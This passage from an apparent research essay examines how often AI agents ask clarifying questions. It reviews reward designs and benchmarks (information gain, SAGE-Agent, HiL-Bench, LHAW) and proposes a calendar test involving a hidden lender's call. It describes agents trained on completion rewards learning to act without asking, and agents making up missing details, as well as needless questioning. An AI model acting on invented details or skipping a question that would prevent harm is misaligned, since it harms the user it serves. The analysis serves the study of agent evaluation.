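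Anthropic shows the exact rates only in a chart. *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a post by the software company Cosmic, puts them at 16.4% of turns for questions from the agent and 7.1% for interruptions by users on the most complex tasks. The interruption rate is plausible, since Anthropic reports that new users interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%.

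These were the commonest reasons the agent stopped:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of these stops concern how to do the work or something the agent needs to continue. Some requests for approval may have protected a goal the user hadn't mentioned, but the categories don't show how many. The most common reason people interrupted, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In those cases, they noticed a problem that the agent hadn't raised. Programmers can often do this because they are watching the work, but users are unlikely to watch an agent tidy a calendar.

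The increase in questions as tasks get more complex is encouraging for difficult projects, but it doesn't help with the Thursday call. Moving a calendar entry is among the simplest tasks, so an agent with this habit would be least likely to ask about it. In the same study, Claude rated the risk of other agents' actions from 1 to 10, and automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7. Rescheduling a call would probably get a similar rating, regardless of who R. was.

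Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as a planning mode may affect the rates. Claude also did the classification. The study therefore shows how often the agent asks, but not how often it fails to ask when it should.

### Why rewarding completion can discourage questions

Developers improve agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely. Trinh and colleagues point out that if the reward depends only on completing the task, an agent that makes a lucky guess scores the same as one that asks first to make sure.

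That alone wouldn't discourage questions, because asking would still raise the average reward when guesses often fail. But most training tasks may already include everything the agent needs to know. Suppose 90% do, and each question lowers the reward by 0.05 because it takes time. In the other 10%, asking raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%. An agent that always asks gains 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 per task on average and loses 0.05, so training would push it towards never asking. It would learn to ask selectively only if it could already tell some of the tasks with missing information from the rest. If nobody in the training environment can answer, asking never raises the reward.

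The effect is worse when the reward doesn't cover the thing at risk. Suppose an agent's reward is the share of Thursday's twelve entries that it clears. It earns 1 for moving them all, but only 11/12, or 0.92, if it asks about R. and leaves the lender's call in place. Training on this reward would teach the agent to move the call.

Some of the habit may come from earlier training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a text. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Ask* that agents tend to make up a missing detail when a tool requires one, and attributed this to that training. A model that has learned to continue any text can easily fill in a blank with something plausible.

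### Rewarding a question for what it reveals

One remedy is to reward the question itself. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small "clarifier" model to ask questions on behalf of a separate agent. The training tasks came from a simulated retailer whose customers gave vague instructions.

1. The agent uses a tool, such as an order search, and gets a result.
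2. The clarifier reads everything so far and writes several possible questions. It can also decide that no question is needed.
3. A simulated customer answers each question. The customer gives information only if the question is specific and relevant, because otherwise the clarifier could earn rewards with the same vague question every time.
4. The clarifier's model estimates how likely the customer's true goal is, written out in full, with and without each question and answer. The reward is the difference.
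5. Training makes questions with above-average rewards more likely.

If x is the conversation so far, Q the question, A the answer, G the true goal and L its length in tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes), the reward is

R = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] / L.

Suppose the goal is 50 tokens long and the answer makes ten of them e (about 2.7) times as likely. The log probability of each of those ten rises by 1, so the reward is 10/50 = 0.2. If the clarifier stays silent, the probabilities don't change and the reward is zero. A distracting exchange can make the goal harder to predict and earn a negative reward, so silence is sometimes the best choice.

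The researchers trained the clarifier on 500 retail conversations and tested it with five different agents. They used 115 new retail tasks and 50 tasks for an airline, which had different tools and rules:

| | No questions | Untrained clarifier (8 billion parameters) | Trained clarifier (1.7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail tasks completed | 22.8% | 21.9% | 24.2% |
| Airline tasks completed | 24.5% | 24.0% | 29.9% |
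| Questions per task | 0 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

The skill carried over to the airline setting, where the gain was 5.4 points, larger than in the shop. On 50 tasks, that is fewer than three extra tasks per agent. But all five agents improved with the trained clarifier in both settings, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

The gains were small partly because missing information wasn't the main obstacle. The weakest Qwen agent completed 15.4% of tasks from vague instructions and only 18% when it had the customer's full intentions from the start. With the trained clarifier, it completed 17.8%, nearly all the improvement possible from better information.

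The choice of reward mattered more than whether the agent asked questions. When the researchers instead rewarded questions that another language model judged to be good, the same agent did equally well on retail tasks but worse on airline tasks. Its success rate on airline tasks was 14.3% without questions, 17.3% with the information reward, and 8.0% with the reward based on the model's judgment. Questions that seem sensible to a judge may not get the agent any information it can use.

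### Rewarding a question when the action is uncertain

Suri and colleagues start from the details a tool needs before it can run. Suppose the agent has to book a room for the moved call, and three days and two rooms are possible. If all the choices are equally likely, its certainty about any one booking is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

SAGE-Agent uses this certainty to choose its questions. Learning the day would raise the agent's certainty to 1/2, a gain of 1/3, while learning the room would raise it to 1/3, a gain of only 1/6, so it asks about the day first. The method subtracts a penalty from a question's gain for asking about the same detail again, and stops asking when the best question would add too little.

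The researchers used the same idea to train models on When2Call, a collection of requests in which the model must ask a question, use a tool, decline or answer directly. The training had three steps:

1. The model tries several responses to the same request. Each gets a basic reward for using the right format, choosing the right kind of response and, if it uses a tool, getting the details right.
2. The researchers multiply the reward for a tool call by the model's certainty, and the reward for a question by 1 minus its certainty.
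3. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

In the room example, a tool call would keep a sixth of its basic reward and a question would keep five-sixths. At 90% certainty, the tool call would keep 90% and the question 10%. The model therefore learns to ask when it has many possible actions and to act when it has one.

| Model | Before training | Basic reward | Reward weighted by certainty |
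|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 36.5% | 55.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 36.7% | 45.1% | 62.9% |

These figures are the shares of correct choices when the model responded freely. Training improved the 3-billion-parameter model less in two other tests: from 39.5% to 44.7% when it chose from a list of responses, and from 34.5% to 35.9% when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave each response. Training may therefore have changed how the model responds more than its underlying ability to recognize when a question is needed. The researchers reported the best of three training runs. The training and test requests came from the same collection, so the results don't show whether the skill carries over to other work.

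### Learning to ask in one job and using it in another

Trinh and colleagues tested transfer more directly. They trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 120 database tasks and, separately, on 120 code-repair tasks. The model earned 0.3 for each question that found a new blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also earned a reward equal to the fraction of the task's blockers it had found, but nothing for completing the task.

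The trained models asked about more blockers, wasted fewer questions and completed more of the 30 held-out tasks of each kind. The model trained on databases also got better at asking about code, and the model trained on code got better at asking about databases, though these gains were smaller. This transfer is the best evidence so far that asking is partly a general skill, since a gap in a database is quite different from a gap in a program.

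The reward implies a particular view of what a question costs. With four blockers, finding a new one earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in all. A question is therefore worth asking if

0.55p > 0.1(1 − p),

which means that p, its chance of hitting a blocker, is above about 15%. A person might prefer a higher threshold for questions about fonts and a much lower one for questions about loans, but the reward treats all blockers alike. Every training task also had at least three blockers, so the model got no practice at recognising when it should ask nothing.

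### Why the lender's call is missing from these tests

In most of these tests, the task can't succeed without the hidden detail, so the agent has a gap to find. The lender's call has no such gap, and the rules for building the tests tend to exclude cases like it.

*LHAW* discards a variant if agents reliably reach the same outcome and that outcome is a valid response to the shortened instructions. For example, deleting the ages from "find all users between 18 and 34" leaves a sensible request for all users. Removing such cases is reasonable, because an agent can't be blamed for doing what it was asked. But a sensible request can still leave out what the person needs, as "move what you can off Thursday afternoon" does.

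HiL-Bench requires that the answer to each blocker appear nowhere in the agent's files, whereas the lender's deadline is in an old email. The benchmark also excludes requirements that no reasonable engineer would think of. This keeps the test fair, but the unstated goals that are most dangerous to miss may be ones a reasonable assistant wouldn't think of.

In *AM-Bench*, agents seldom asked about missing constraints. On *LHAW*'s tool tasks, however, the option to ask raised Claude Opus 4.5's success by 41 points when a constraint was missing, compared with 31 when the goal was missing. These results are compatible because the benchmarks use different kinds of constraints. Those in *LHAW* include thresholds and filters that an agent needs to produce an answer, such as what makes a customer one of the "top" customers. Those in *AM-Bench* were prohibitions that the agent could break without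 noticing.

Neither training method bases its reward on how much harm a question prevents. Under Suri and colleagues' method, the agent is 100% certain because it knows which call to move, and to what day and time. A question then loses all its reward, so training would teach the agent not to ask. Deng and colleagues' reward could favour a question about the loan, but only if someone had written the loan into the goal used for training. Even then, the reward would depend on how many words the answer helped to predict.

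*Implicit Intelligence* is one of the tests that give agents clear requests with hidden harm, but its agents couldn't ask anyone questions. High scores on tests of whether agents ask questions are therefore good evidence that an agent will notice a missing detail, but weak evidence that it will ask about a routine action that seems complete.

### Simulated users who always know the answer

The simulated users are another limitation because they reply at once, can see the correct answer, and answer the hundredth question as carefully as the first. If an agent asked "May I move the call with R.?", a simulated user would look up R. and refuse. A real user might say yes and remember the lender an hour later.

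*ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) makes its simulated users less reliable by giving them six personalities and noisy replies. All ten models it tested still tended to ask too few questions. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real users may give incomplete or ambiguous answers over several turns, but leave this to later work.

A stricter simulated user can create another problem by discouraging useful broad questions. In HiL-Bench, a question that is too broad counts as irrelevant, and Deng and colleagues' simulated customer reveals nothing in response to a general question. These rules stop an agent from fishing for information. But an agent that has seen only R.'s address can't ask a specific question about a loan it doesn't know exists. At best, it can ask, "Does anything depend on this call happening on Thursday?" Under HiL-Bench's reward, a question that broad would probably lose 0.1, so this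 training could teach the agent not to ask the one question that would save the loan.

### A test for a clear request with hidden harm

A test of the missing case could give the agent a full calendar and inbox, an instruction to clear an afternoon, and someone to ask. It would use several versions of the same call:

| What the agent can find | What is true | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
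| R. works at a bank, and an email sets a Friday deadline | The loan is still open | Leave the call and explain why |
| The same, plus a later email confirming the loan | Nothing depends on the call | Move it without asking |
| R. works at a bank, and there are no emails | The principal arranged a loan by telephone | Ask |
| R. works at a bank, and there are no emails | R. is an old friend | Ask |
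| R. is a colleague, and the call repeats every week | Nothing depends on the call | Move it without asking |

The harmless versions closely resemble the harmful ones, so an agent can't score well by asking about every call or reacting to the word "bank". *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simpler form of this design. It removes words such as "black" or "leather" from half of its shopping requests and leaves the other half complete, so an agent can make a mistake either by asking or by staying silent.

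The two versions without emails look identical to the agent, so the test shouldn't reward a question in one and count it as a mistake in the other. It could instead add up the minutes the principal loses across a realistic mix of calls, using the earlier figures of 3 minutes for a question, 20 for leaving a harmless call in place and 2,000 for moving a crucial one.

The simulated principal should also become less attentive as it gets more questions. Suppose 500 calls include one crucial call with a bank, five harmless calls with banks and 494 other harmless calls. In this example, a principal who gets few questions recognises the crucial call 90% of the time, but one who is asked about every call recognises it 5% of the time. The 5% figure is the rate at which Claude Code's testers caught a dangerous command after 50 or more prompts.

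| Agent | Questions | Minutes lost with a principal who is always right | Minutes lost with a principal who tires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Asks about every call | 500 | 1,500 | 3,400 |
| Asks only about calls with banks | 6 | 18 | 218 |

Asking about everything seems better than never asking if the user never tires, but it is much worse if the user does. On a test that scored only how much of the calendar the agent cleared, the agent that never asks would rank highest.

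Crucial calls are too rare for a random sample to include enough of them, so the designers could construct 200. That is enough to estimate how often the agent misses crucial calls to within about 7 percentage points. The designers could then weight the results as if one call in 500 were crucial. They should separately score whether the agent uses the principal's answer, by checking that a call the principal said to keep is still on Thursday after the agent has finished the rest of the afternoon.

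The principal's memory would be the hardest part to simulate. Getting better figures than the 90% and 5% used here would require asking people about their own appointments while they are busy with something else.
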